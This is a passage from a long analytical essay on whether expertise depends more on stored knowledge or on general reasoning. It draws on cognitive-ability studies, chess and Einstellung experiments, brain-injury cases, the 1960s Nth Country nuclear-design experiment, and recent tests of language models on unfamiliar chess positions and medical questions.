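|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 747 | 0.34 |
| 13 to 24 months | 5,234 | 0.21 |
| 25 to 36 months | 2,338 | 0.19 |
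| 37 months or more | 1,769 | 0.22 |

*The Validity of General Cognitive Ability Predicting Job-Specific Performance Is Stable* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2024) reports that the correlation between general ability and job performance falls after the first year and then holds steady. An earlier analysis of data from the same project found that, within the periods compared, the group with the lowest aptitude never reached the level at which the highest group had started. Supervisors' ratings of civilian workers show a similar pattern, with a correlation of 0.20 even after ten years in the job.

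But most soldiers with three years in a job are competent rather than outstanding, so these results don't show how well general ability predicts performance at the top of a profession. The aptitude test also measures much more than reasoning. It covers word knowledge, reading comprehension, mathematics knowledge and arithmetic reasoning, most of which people learn at school.

### The path from ability to performance

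People with higher ability might perform better at work because they reason better about each task, or because they have learned more about the job. Hunter tried to separate these two explanations with path analysis, which divides the correlation between two variables among the routes by which one might influence the other. In his model, ability affects performance both directly and through job knowledge, and supervisors' ratings depend on both job knowledge and performance.

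Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986), in *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance*, applied this approach to 1,474 people from four studies and added job experience as another source of knowledge. Ability correlated 0.46 with job knowledge. To see how the model works, assume that an increase of one standard deviation in knowledge raises performance by 0.6 standard deviations, and that ability has a direct effect of 0.1. The total effect of ability is then

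0.1 + 0.46 × 0.6 ≈ 0.38

With these assumed figures, nearly three quarters of the effect would come through knowledge. In the real analysis, too, ability and experience both influenced performance largely through what people knew about the job.

*The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship* reports a smaller study with the same result. Two hundred undergraduates took an ability test and a written test of job knowledge, then dispatched trucks in a computer simulation. Job knowledge predicted their performance better than ability did and accounted for ability's effect on it.

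Path analysis depends on which causal links the researcher assumes. If conscientious people both study their job harder and work more carefully, some of the apparent effect of knowledge is due to conscientiousness. A test of job knowledge may also overlap with the performance test, since a soldier who can write down the steps for repairing a tank has already shown part of what the hands-on test measures. Still, the results fit the evidence from football stories and poker, in which specific knowledge usually predicted performance better than general ability did.

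Most employment tests mix reasoning with learned material, so they can't show which of the two matters more at work. To find out, Bennett Postlethwaite sorted the tests in more than 400 studies into fluid tests, which measure reasoning, and crystallized tests, which measure learned knowledge. Crystallized tests better predicted school and college grades, success in training and job performance. He had expected this, since learning and working both draw heavily on what people already know. But someone who has learned a lot of general material has probably also learned a lot about their trade, so a crystallized score may partly reflect job knowledge that the test doesn't measure directly. The result therefore doesn't show that general knowledge, such as vocabulary, is itself useful to an electrician.

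Tests of subject knowledge predict research success better than tests of general ability in a meta-analysis described by Hambrick and colleagues, even though scientific research should rely more on reasoning because its problems are new by definition. The meta-analysis covered the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use to select doctoral students. The exam has a general part, covering verbal and mathematical skills, and separate tests in subjects such as chemistry. General scores correlated 0.15 with how often other researchers later cited the students' publications, and subject scores correlated 0.20. For the amount of research the students produced, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.17. Corrections raised all four correlations, but those for the subject tests remained higher.

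General ability still makes a difference among very able people. Another study followed more than 2,300 children who had scored in the top 1 per cent on a university entrance test by the age of 13. Those at the 99.9th percentile were about five times as likely as those at the 99.1st to publish in a scientific or technical journal, and about three times as likely to obtain a patent. But the more able children may have gone to better universities and learned more science, so we cannot tell from the study whether they succeeded by reasoning better or by knowing more.

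### Deliberate practice

Ericsson argued that differences between experts come mainly from deliberate practice, which is effortful training on specific weaknesses, usually with a teacher and prompt feedback. In 1993 he and his colleagues found that the best violinists at a Berlin academy had practised alone for many more hours than the less accomplished students. He thought practice builds mechanisms that gradually bypass general abilities, and he and two co-authors wrote in 2007 that IQ has no correlation with expert performance in chess, music, sport or medicine. Michigan State University's *Study links intelligence and chess skill* (2016) presents the chess meta-analysis as a refutation of theories that expertise comes only from intensive training. The result for chess as a whole does count against such theories, but the correlation of about 0.10 among ranked players is close to what Ericsson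 predicted. His critics have a stronger argument, which is that practice explains only part of the variation in performance. In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies and found that practice accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in games, 21 per cent in music, 18 per cent in sport and less than 1 per cent in the professions. Ericsson replied that many of these studies had counted activities that were not deliberate practice, such as playing in matches. That may well be true, especially in the professions, where people seldom record their training, but even if practice accounted for a much larger share, other influences could still matter.

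The first premise of the removal argument, that expert performance depends on a large store of learned material, is compatible with both sides of this dispute. If Ericsson was right that practice explains nearly everything, experts owe their performance to what practice has left in memory, including procedures that no written test would detect. Ability also matters if his critics are right, but much of its effect may come from helping people learn faster.

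### Differences between people and the effect of losing knowledge

These correlations describe differences among people who all have some knowledge and some ability to reason. Every ranked chess player knows a great deal about chess, and every soldier in the hands-on tests had been trained for the job. The removal argument concerns people who have lost their knowledge. They would be far outside the range measured, so the correlations don't show how well they would perform.

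Suppose the quality of a person's work is knowledge multiplied by ability. In a profession where everyone has had similar training, knowledge averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 5. Ability also averages 100 but has a standard deviation of 15, and the two are unrelated. Ability then accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in quality and knowledge for only about 10. Knowledge's share is small because people in the profession differ little in what they know, not because knowledge hardly matters. Someone with no knowledge would produce nothing of value, however able they were.

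It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overestimate how much performance depends on knowledge. Suppose that in another profession everyone gets 900 points of performance from reasoning, and knowledge adds anywhere from 0 to 100. Differences in knowledge then explain all the differences in performance, because reasoning doesn't vary. But removing all that knowledge would lower even the best performers' scores by only a tenth. So the correlation between knowledge and performance, whether high or low, doesn't prove how much expertise would survive without the knowledge.

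Hunter's path model doesn't avoid this problem. Its direct effect measures how much ability matters among people with equal knowledge of the job, and everyone in the studies knew at least something about it. A direct effect of only 0.1 therefore doesn't show that ability without knowledge is worth very little. The model doesn't estimate what a very able person could do after losing all knowledge of the job, and extrapolating that far would be guesswork.

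The same caution applies to the figures that most favour knowledge. The correlation of 0.68 between chess knowledge and ratings is good evidence that stronger players know more, as we would expect if knowledge made them strong. But some of the correlation could arise because stronger players study more, or because people who reason well learn more chess. To find out what expertise depends on, researchers have to study people who lose either their knowledge or their ability to reason and keep the other.

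### When reasoning declines

Old age comes closer to such a test, because fluid ability falls while most knowledge remains. If chess skill depended mainly on fluid reasoning, players should start to decline in their twenties. Arpad Elo, the physicist who devised the chess rating system, found that masters tend to peak in their mid-thirties and play about as well at 63 as they did at 21. The records probably understate the effect of ageing, since players who decline badly may stop competing. Even so, few people in their sixties would do as well on abstract puzzles as they did when they were young.

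Neil Charness's 1981 research, which also measured search depth, compared chess players aged 16 to 64. The older players remembered positions less well than younger players of the same rating, but they chose equally good moves after less search. This suggests that they compensated with knowledge, for example by judging a position correctly without calculating as far. However, because Charness compared players with equal ratings, the result does not show that a typical player keeps their strength with age. An older player whose skill had faded would have a lower rating and would be compared with weaker young players.

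Masunaga and Horn also studied ageing among the 263 Go players. Older players generally did worse on standard tests of reasoning and memory. On tests of the same abilities with Go material, the decline with age was smaller among players with greater expertise and seemed to disappear at the highest levels. Horn concluded that experts develop a form of reasoning within their field that ageing affects much less than it affects fluid intelligence. This complicates his and Cattell's original distinction, because if reasoning about Go survives when general reasoning declines, it must depend largely on what the player has learned. But the researchers tested players of different ages at one time, so they could not see how any one player changed.

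Crossword puzzles are an even clearer case of knowledge making up for age. In four studies, each with about 200 adults, David Hambrick, Timothy Salthouse and Elizabeth Meinz found that older people tended to solve more of a puzzle than younger people, mainly because of their general knowledge and vocabulary. Abstract reasoning contributed little. Experience with crosswords did not seem to protect reasoning, which declined with age about as much in regular solvers as in other people. However, crosswords depend unusually heavily on knowing words, because the ingenuity that a cryptic clue may require cannot supply a word the solver has never met.

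Injuries to the front of the brain can reduce fluid ability much more abruptly. Some patients with frontal-lobe damage managed their lives badly despite having normal or even high IQs, which had long puzzled doctors. In 1995 John Duncan, Paul Burgess and Hazel Emslie suggested that these patients scored well partly because the IQ tests relied heavily on knowledge acquired before the injury. They studied three such patients who scored well above average on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which includes questions on vocabulary and general information. The patients scored more than 20 points lower on Cattell's Culture Fair test, which uses only unfamiliar shapes and patterns. Healthy people and patients with damage further back in the brain did not show the same gap.

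These patients resemble Hebb's R.M., who kept his vocabulary after brain surgery but failed at unfamiliar puzzles. But a good vocabulary score does not mean a patient could still do skilled work. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant, known as E.V.R., who had an operation in his thirties to remove a tumour pressing on his frontal lobes. His IQ remained superior, and he could talk sensibly about business and current affairs. Yet he could not keep a job, because he arrived late and failed to organise his work. He also lost his savings in a reckless venture.

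E.V.R. also did well on many laboratory tests of reasoning, so a loss of fluid intelligence can't fully explain his difficulties. He apparently had the knowledge and could solve a problem when someone set it out for him, but he could no longer decide what to do next on his own. Most professions require that ability, and vocabulary tests and abstract puzzles don't measure it well.

The ageing players and the crossword solvers are good evidence that stored knowledge can support high performance when reasoning has weakened, at least on familiar kinds of task. This favours the first premise of the removal argument. But these people, like R.M., lost reasoning and kept knowledge, and removal would do the reverse. Calculation may not be able to replace an old player's stored patterns, even though the patterns can replace some of the calculation.

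## How experts perform without their specialised knowledge

Researchers cannot remove an expert's knowledge of a field and then watch the expert work. They have come closest by giving experts problems just outside their speciality or from another field. Brain disease occasionally destroys knowledge but spares other abilities. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory also asked a few able physicists to do a job without access to the secret part of the subject.

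### Chess players outside their openings

Serious chess players study a few openings closely and know the rest only in outline. Each opening tends to produce its own pawn formations and plans, which last well into the middle of the game, so two players with the same rating may know quite different parts of chess.

In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested chess players who specialised in one of two openings. The players ranged from candidate master (rated 2000 to 2200, just below master) to grandmaster. They recalled positions and looked for the best move, both in their own opening and in the other group's. Each group's opening was unfamiliar to the other, so a difference between familiar and unfamiliar positions could not arise simply because one set was harder. In *No level up!* (2014), Gobet, Johnston and colleagues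 add that the experiment also included neutral positions, which were hard to assign to any opening, and that all but one of the players did best on positions from their own opening.

Within their speciality, chess players remembered positions and solved problems about as well as people rated one standard deviation (200 Elo points) higher. Similarly, Chassy and Gobet (2011) report in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* that a grandmaster plays only like a master outside the speciality.

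However, the players kept much of their skill. The average rating is about 1500, so a grandmaster at 2500 is five standard deviations above the average player, and would still be four above after losing one. General reasoning ability may not explain the skill that remained. A grandmaster who has never specialised in an opening still knows the common tactics and endgames, and has seen the opening in other people's games. The players lacked only a small part of a master's chess knowledge, so we can't infer from the result how much skill they would keep if they lost all of it.

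The players also considered fewer moves in their own opening, and followed each one further, than they did outside it. In the Swiss experiment, class A players differed from masters in much the same way. That experiment left open whether masters look deeper because they reason better or because they know more. In this study the same people searched more deeply when they knew the type of position, so knowledge must explain at least part of the difference. Outside their speciality the players fell back on a broader search, but it did not make up for what they didn't know.

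Chess players would be slow to work out their opening knowledge again. Chassy and Gobet call this knowledge "compiled search", because it stores the results of decades of games and analysis by many people in a form that a student can learn. To estimate how much of it players have, they found where a player first left the recorded lines in each of 76,562 games from 2008, and assumed that this player knew all the moves up to that point. Stronger players stayed in the recorded lines for longer, and Chassy and Gobet estimate that a master has memorised about 100,000 opening moves.

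That figure depends on how many good alternatives there are at each turn, and a player can also find a standard move without having memorised it. Where the knowledge came from matters more here than the exact amount. Chess players may need several years and hundreds of games to find out whether a single new move is good. A master who forgot the openings could relearn them from books far sooner than rediscover them by playing.

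### When knowledge gets in the way

Sometimes an expert would do better without a piece of knowledge, because a familiar solution comes to mind and keeps them from finding a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

In 1942, Abraham Luchins used water-measuring problems to show that practising one method can keep people from noticing a simpler one. With jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 quarts, a person can measure 100 quarts by filling the largest jug and pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After five problems of this kind, Luchins asked for 20 quarts from jugs of 23, 49 and 3. The old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does 23 − 3. More than 80 per cent of people missed the shorter method. On a later problem that only the shorter method could solve, 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of people who had not done the practice problems.

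Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, ran a similar test on strong chess players, relying on their years of study instead of the practice problems. In the first experiment, White could force checkmate in five moves with the smothered mate, a queen sacrifice that all young players learn, or in three with a less familiar line. The players were told to find the shortest win and had unlimited time. Those who missed it then saw the position with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the shorter win. Weaker players saw only this second version.

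| Players | Number | Found the shorter win with the familiar one available (%) | Found it with the familiar one blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 6 | 100 | not tested |
| International masters | 6 | 50 | 100 |
| Masters | 11 | 18 | 100 |
| Candidate masters | 11 | 0 | 100 |
| Class A (1800–2000) | 8 | not tested | 63 |
| Class B (1600–1800) | 8 | not tested | 13 |
| Class C (1400–1600) | 8 | not tested | 0 |

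With the smothered mate available, international masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, masters about as well as Class B, and candidate masters no better than Class C. In each case the familiar solution lowered their performance by about three standard deviations of skill, or 600 rating points. A second experiment, with positions closer to those in ordinary games, found a drop of about the same size. Twelve other experts who looked at both solutions guessed that 59 per cent of candidate masters would find the shorter win, but none did.

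The comparison slightly favours the weaker players, who kept looking because they had found nothing, whereas the experts already had a forced win and spent only about ten seconds trying to improve on it. The loss of 600 points therefore measures how often the experts found one particular solution. Missing that solution would rarely lose them a game, since the smothered mate also wins. But lack of effort does not fully explain why some experts missed it. All of them looked for something better, and those who failed looked for about as long as those who succeeded. When the same researchers later recorded players' eye movements, players who said they were searching for a new idea kept looking at the squares that mattered for the old one.

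In chess, at least, the players with the most knowledge were the least likely to get stuck, and those with the least usually failed even when nothing distracted them, so these results don't show that a reasoner with less knowledge would see more clearly. In a third experiment, 12 specialists in one opening correctly rejected a standard plan because of a detail in the position. They then saw a similar position in which the detail was still there but the plan worked. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan, and none of the seven weaker players did. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that greater expertise makes people more flexible, and they attribute much of this flexibility to knowledge.

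They also describe an experiment in which bridge players faced a computer under altered rules. Changes to the deep structure of the game disrupted experts more than novices because the experts' old habits interfered. The experts still played better than the novices because enough of what they knew still applied.

### Experts in another field

The less a new task has in common with an expert's own, the less of the expertise carries over. Gobet and colleagues cite studies in which chess players showed no advantage at remembering abstract shapes or at the Tower of London, a puzzle that requires planning a series of moves. A chess master's ability to look many moves ahead evidently doesn't carry over to every problem that involves planning.

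A 1983 study by James Voss and his colleagues included people working further outside their own field. It asked participants to imagine that they were the Soviet minister of agriculture and had to increase production after several years of poor harvests. Specialists on the Soviet Union spent about a quarter of their answers working out what kind of problem it was. They considered its history and how Soviet politics limited reform, looked for an underlying cause, and then argued for a general policy to address it. Undergraduates went almost straight to solutions. They tended to list separate causes and propose a remedy for each, such as better machinery if the machinery was poor.

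Professional chemists answered much as the undergraduates did. They had years of scientific training and were presumably good at reasoning, but they didn't know what earlier governments had tried or why it had failed, so they had little to analyse. The study had only a few people in each group, and the problem has no correct answer. The problem also suited the chemists badly, because a minister can't run a controlled experiment on the Soviet economy. A fairer test of what skills scientists keep outside their field would use a task that calls for scientific method.

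In 1993, Jan Maarten Schraagen had psychologists and students think aloud while they designed an experiment on how people taste different brands of cola. Some of the psychologists specialised in this kind of research, while others were experienced at designing experiments in different areas. These outsiders divided the job into smaller problems and solved them in a sensible order, but their designs were considerably worse than the specialists'. A taste researcher knows, for example, that one sample can affect the taste of the next, which an outsider may not think of. According to Schraagen, when experts worked outside their area, their reasoning kept its form but its content was worse.

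Christian Schunn and John Anderson found a similar result in 1999. Their subjects designed experiments to find out why people remember material better when they spread out their study sessions, and a computer program simulated the outcomes. The social and developmental psychologists among them lacked the memory researchers' knowledge of the field but shared many of their skills, which they had learned in their own fields. For example, both groups designed experiments around the theories being tested and went back to those theories when the results came in. Many bright undergraduates failed to do this, so intelligence alone was not enough.

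In both studies, the psychologists kept their ways of organising the work and judging evidence, but their sense of which explanations were likely, and of what tends to go wrong with a particular kind of material, did not carry over. Gobet and colleagues interpret this research as showing that experts fall back on general methods when they have no specialised ones, and lose some of their expertise by doing so. This supports the earlier concern that methods learned in one field would remain after another field's knowledge was removed.

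How far experts can adapt also depends on how they learned. In 1986 the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished two kinds of expertise. Routine experts perform familiar tasks quickly and accurately but have trouble when the task changes. Adaptive experts understand why their procedures work, so they can alter them or invent new ones. For example, a routine expert can make a perfect sponge cake from a recipe, while an adaptive expert knows what the eggs do and can work out how to replace them.

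Adaptive expertise differs from fluid reasoning because it depends on a mental model of the subject, which people have to acquire. Inagaki found that young children who had kept goldfish could make sensible predictions about frogs, which they had never kept, by reasoning from what they knew about goldfish. Children who hadn't kept goldfish could reason just as well but had less knowledge to draw on. Losing the model would also make the cook less adaptable. However, someone who understands a neighbouring subject well may have enough of a model to make some progress in one they have never studied.

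### An artist with amnesia

Disease can remove a person's knowledge, though never precisely. Lonni Sue Johnson was a successful American illustrator who drew covers for *The New Yorker*, played the viola and flew her own plane. In 2007 a viral brain infection destroyed most of her hippocampus and damaged nearby areas. The hippocampus is essential for forming new memories of facts and events. After the infection, she remembered very little of her life and forgot new experiences within a few minutes.

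Emma Gregory, Michael McCloskey and Barbara Landau of Johns Hopkins University tested her general knowledge and reported in 2014 that her losses were broader and deeper than any previously documented in this kind of amnesia. The losses extended to subjects she had been an expert on. For example, she had spent her working life in art but did badly on questions about famous paintings.

Yet she could still draw, read music and play the viola. In 2016 the same group, with Zoe Ovans, reported that she did far better on questions about practising her skills, such as watercolour techniques or how to handle a plane, than on questions about general facts. So she had kept the ability to explain much of what a painter or pilot has to do, as well as the movements of her hands.

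Johnson's illness seems to have spared much of the knowledge she used when she worked, while destroying much of what she knew about art. Someone who judged her artistic ability from an art history quiz would have wrongly concluded that most of it was gone. Her case doesn't show that skill can survive without stored knowledge, because technique is stored knowledge too.

Her performance as an artist is harder to assess. She did not start drawing again until her family encouraged her, and the pictures were unlike her earlier work, many of them built around word puzzles. The tests did not measure whether she could still complete a commission to a client's requirements, which would also have required her to remember the commission. A single patient with widespread damage can't establish which kinds of knowledge usually survive together.

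### Physicists without the secrets

In the early 1960s the United States government worried about how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the Soviet Union already had them, and officials called the next, unknown country the Nth. A US weapons design laboratory in California, now called Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, decided to test how much protection secrecy gave. The aim, as the Nuclear Museum quotes it, was to see whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons", could produce a credible design from unclassified sources.

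The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, has released much of what is public about the Nth Country Experiment. It began in the spring of 1964 with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates in physics. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but had to avoid all classified material. The committee that supervised them communicated only in writing, in case a surprised expression gave something away. When the physicists wanted to test part of their design, they described the test on paper and the laboratory sent back a result.

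The laboratory had planned for one year, but the physicists took about three, partly because they chose a design that interested them more over a simpler kind. The project ended in the spring of 1967 with a hypothetical test, in which weapons specialists at Livermore assessed the design. After the final briefing, James Frank, the veteran designer who edited the report, told the physicists that it would have worked, with an explosion on the scale of the one at Hiroshima.

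This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to prevent dangerous work by withholding a narrow body of knowledge. The government had kept the design of these weapons secret for two decades, but two or three newcomers reconstructed enough of it in about three person-years, an amount of labour that a state could easily supply.

But the physicists still had almost all the related knowledge. They had doctorates in physics and could draw on two decades of published research on relevant subjects. They also knew that such a weapon was possible, which the scientists of the wartime Manhattan Project did not know when they started. Frank was later asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, and he thought not. Livermore hired selectively, and he put the three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The experiment had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it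 how ordinary physicists would have done, or what these three could have managed without a library.

The physicists did not build a weapon, and *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), an article on a blog about nuclear secrecy, criticises headlines that said they had. Their plans assumed that the imaginary country already had the necessary factories and workshops, with several hundred people to run them. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives an incomplete list of what a country would need besides the will to build a weapon, including chemists, materials specialists, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a very large project. The experiment tested only the design, which the National Security Archive considers a smaller obstacle than access to the nuclear material.

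### Knowledge that leaves with its holders

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that even designing weapons depends on tacit knowledge, as copying a laser did in Harry Collins's study. They contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can pass on by impersonal means, such as a document or a computer file, according to a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*.

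Part of the evidence comes from weapon designers' accounts of their work. For example, computer simulations of a weapon are only approximate, so designers need judgement about when to trust them, and new designers took years to develop that judgement beside experienced colleagues. The rest comes from history. The Soviet Union obtained detailed information from spies at Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project designed its weapons, and Britain had sent its own scientists to work there. Both countries still took at least as long as the Americans had to get from a laboratory to a first test, although they should have been much quicker if having the right documents were enough.

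MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if all nuclear weapons design stopped, and no new generation learned from the old, the weapons would in an important though qualified sense be uninvented. A country that later wanted them would have to repeat something like the original process of invention. According to an article in The Independent that sets out the argument, this would be much harder than people commonly think, though not impossible.

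Most of the delay in the Soviet and British programmes may instead have come from having to produce nuclear material and build whole industries with less money than the Manhattan Project had. The first tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all succeeded, so within several years their scientists had acquired enough of any tacit knowledge they lacked at the start. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, accordingly treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, along with dismantling the materials and institutions that a weapons programme needs.

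In the Nth Country Experiment, three beginners produced a workable design without working under an experienced designer. This counts against the idea that nobody can design a nuclear weapon without an apprenticeship. It is weaker evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi's account, because much of the tacit knowledge they describe concerns how to make things and get them to work, and the three physicists never had to make anything. Frank thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find real understanding much harder to transfer.

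The physicists also had help that an isolated team would lack. AlphaZero could rediscover chess strategy because it was given the rules, which determine the exact result of every move. At Livermore, the results came from laboratory staff who had designed nuclear weapons for years. They could answer on paper a question that a newcomer would have had to settle by building and testing something.

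## Whether knowledge and reasoning come apart in language models

Researchers can test a language model in ways they can't test a person. They can control how much it reasons before it answers, and they can delete parts of its network to see which abilities suffer. But they seldom know exactly what a model has learned, because most developers don't publish the text they train on. A correct answer may come from reasoning or from memory of a similar question in that text.

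### Chess positions no one has seen

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, avoided this problem by using positions whose familiarity they could estimate. They made three sets of 500 positions. The familiar positions came from openings, and each had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players. For the less familiar set, a program played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal starting position, and the researchers kept only positions absent from the database. The unfamiliar positions had the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

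Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to name the best move. The researchers then used the chess program Stockfish to measure how much the move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, or centipawns. A move that takes a player from half a pawn ahead to 0.7 pawns behind loses 120 centipawns. A move that loses fewer than 10 is about as good as Stockfish's own choice, and one that loses 300 is like giving away a knight. The researchers capped the loss at 1,000 and counted every illegal move as a loss of 1,000.

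The table shows the average loss, with the percentage of illegal moves in brackets. The models gave each move in two notations. The GPT rows show results for one notation and the last two rows for the other, but the pattern was the same in both.

| Model | Familiar | Less familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (62.8) | 893 (82.4) | 989 (95.8) |
| GPT-4o | 175 (14.4) | 514 (28.0) | 849 (67.6) |
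| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (3.0) | 441 (21.0) | 838 (65.0) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (0) | 70 (0) | 287 (12.4) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest setting | 14 (0.2) | 207 (8.2) | 729 (51.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest setting | 35 (2.2) | 434 (17.0) | 830 (72.0) |

Every model did worse as the positions became less familiar. Even when the researchers counted only legal moves, the GPT models without extended reasoning played the unfamiliar positions no better than a program that picks legal moves at random. In one of these positions, White is in check. GPT-3.5 promoted a pawn and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning captured a piece, but both moves were illegal because they left White in check. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 responded to the check, but with a capture that lost the game.

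Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence that the models rely on familiar patterns. The rules are the same in every position, so a player who knows them should need more time in an unfamiliar position but shouldn't break them more often.

However, scattering pieces at random also puts the side to move in check far more often, in 54 per cent of the unfamiliar positions compared with 0.4 per cent of the familiar ones. A player in check has few legal moves, so the same tendency to overlook the rules produces many more illegal moves. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 moved illegally in 21.9 per cent of the unfamiliar positions with a check and only 0.9 per cent of those without one. Checks don't explain the whole increase in illegal moves, since GPT-4o's rate in positions without a check still rose from 32.7 per cent in the less familiar set to 51.7 per cent in the unfamiliar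 one.

The random positions may also be harder. Leela Chess Zero, a specialised program that combines a neural network with search, lost 3.9 centipawns a move in its best set and 53.7 in its worst. Leela learned from games that began normally, so scattered boards are unfamiliar to it too, and its results can't separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. The study had no human comparison group. The researchers cite an experiment in which people looking for checks had an error rate under 1 per cent, even when letters replaced the usual piece symbols, but finding checks is much easier than choosing a move on a scrambled board.

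The models also had to reconstruct the board from a string of letters and numbers, and they may have made some of their mistakes by misreading unusual strings. The specialised chess network described earlier almost always moved legally in unusual positions, so this weakness isn't inherent in the type of network that language models use. The experiment shows that these general-purpose models depended heavily on familiar material, but it doesn't isolate their ability to reason.

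### What more reasoning adds

With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 used about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on each unfamiliar position, roughly 50 pages of text. Compared with minimal reasoning, its average loss fell by about two thirds and its illegal moves by about four fifths. Yet Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning in current models mainly amplifies what they have memorised, partly because the relative gap between familiar and unfamiliar positions grew with more reasoning. In the table, GPT-5's loss on unfamiliar positions is 15 times its loss on familiar ones with minimal reasoning, and 31 times with moderate reasoning.

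This ratio is misleading because the loss on familiar positions is close to zero. If that loss fell from 10 centipawns to 5, the ratio would double even if the model played unfamiliar positions exactly as before. The researchers also calculate that every 1,000 tokens cut the loss by 22.5 per cent in familiar positions and by only 3.8 per cent in unfamiliar ones. But they get these figures by dividing the whole improvement by the number of tokens, and GPT-5 used five times as many on the unfamiliar positions. Even perfect play in those positions would have cut the loss by only 5.9 per cent per 1,000 tokens. The results show that GPT-5 had to reason for much longer in unfamiliar positions and still played them badly, but they don't show that its reasoning was only a form of recall.

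The results for Claude and Gemini probably understate what those models could do, because both ran at their lowest reasoning settings. A length limit also cut off Claude's answers in 40 per cent of the unfamiliar positions. Excluding those answers lowers its rate of illegal moves in the unfamiliar positions from 72.0 to 54.3 per cent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since.

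Pleiss and colleagues also cite low scores on another test of unfamiliar problems, ARC-AGI-3, as a sign that models generalise poorly. The test consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games, but leading models scored below 1 per cent when the test appeared in 2026. Those scores don't show how well newer models generalise.

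Even a high score would not show that a model can reason without knowledge. A model may have learned from similar games how to explore a new one, much as people learn how to design an experiment. Each game also supplies the information needed to solve it, as Horn's hospital puzzle does, because the player can try an action and see what happens.

### Splitting professional questions

Most professional questions require both facts and reasoning. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the mix in 11 sets of medical and biological test questions. They trained a small language model to label each question as mainly knowledge or mainly reasoning, and it labelled 32.8 per cent as mainly reasoning.

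They trained this classifier on questions that already had such labels. They describe the labels as expert annotations, but according to *MedXpertQA* (2025), which introduced the questions, GPT-4o assigned them. A medical expert who independently labelled 100 of the questions agreed with GPT-4o on 79 per cent, so the labels aren't arbitrary. The classifier matched 81 per cent of the original labels, but a simple program that looked only at the length of each question matched 72 per cent, so the split may partly reflect question length.

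One of the reasoning questions describes a mechanic who suddenly becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbour's tractor. He is pale, sweating and wheezing, and his pupils have narrowed. To choose a treatment, a doctor has to infer that a pesticide has probably poisoned him, which requires knowing what such poisoning looks like. The 32.8 per cent figure is therefore the share of questions that require substantial reasoning as well as knowledge. It doesn't mean that a third of medical expertise is reasoning.

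All the general-purpose models did better on the knowledge questions than on the reasoning questions. The strongest, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 77.0 per cent of the knowledge questions right and 68.9 per cent of the reasoning questions. Asking Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, to work step by step raised its score by 8.5 percentage points on the knowledge questions and only 4.7 on the reasoning questions. If the two groups cleanly separated knowledge from reasoning, working step by step should have helped mainly with the reasoning questions.

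Working through a question may help a model retrieve facts it has stored. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in science in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They extracted individual facts from models' worked solutions and gave them to other models along with the question. With these facts, models without extra training in reasoning could outscore their reasoning-trained versions by 10 per cent or more. Facts from a reasoning-trained model's solutions could also help the original model when it had already stored them, apparently because it had failed to retrieve them on its own.

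These experiments don't completely separate knowledge from reasoning, because choosing the right facts is part of solving the problem. A student given the three relevant equations for a physics question also gets a hint about how to answer it.

Yang, Gao and Wu, in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, compared the immediate answers of 15 openly available models with the answers they gave after reasoning. They treated the difference as the contribution of reasoning:

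gain from reasoning = share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled

For example, one model with 14 billion weights changed 9.1 per cent of its answers from wrong to right and 5.5 per cent from right to wrong, a gain of 3.6 percentage points. The average gain was 19.0 points in mathematics and 8.6 in chemistry, but only 0.5 in biology and medicine. QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason, gained 4.6 points in biology and medicine.

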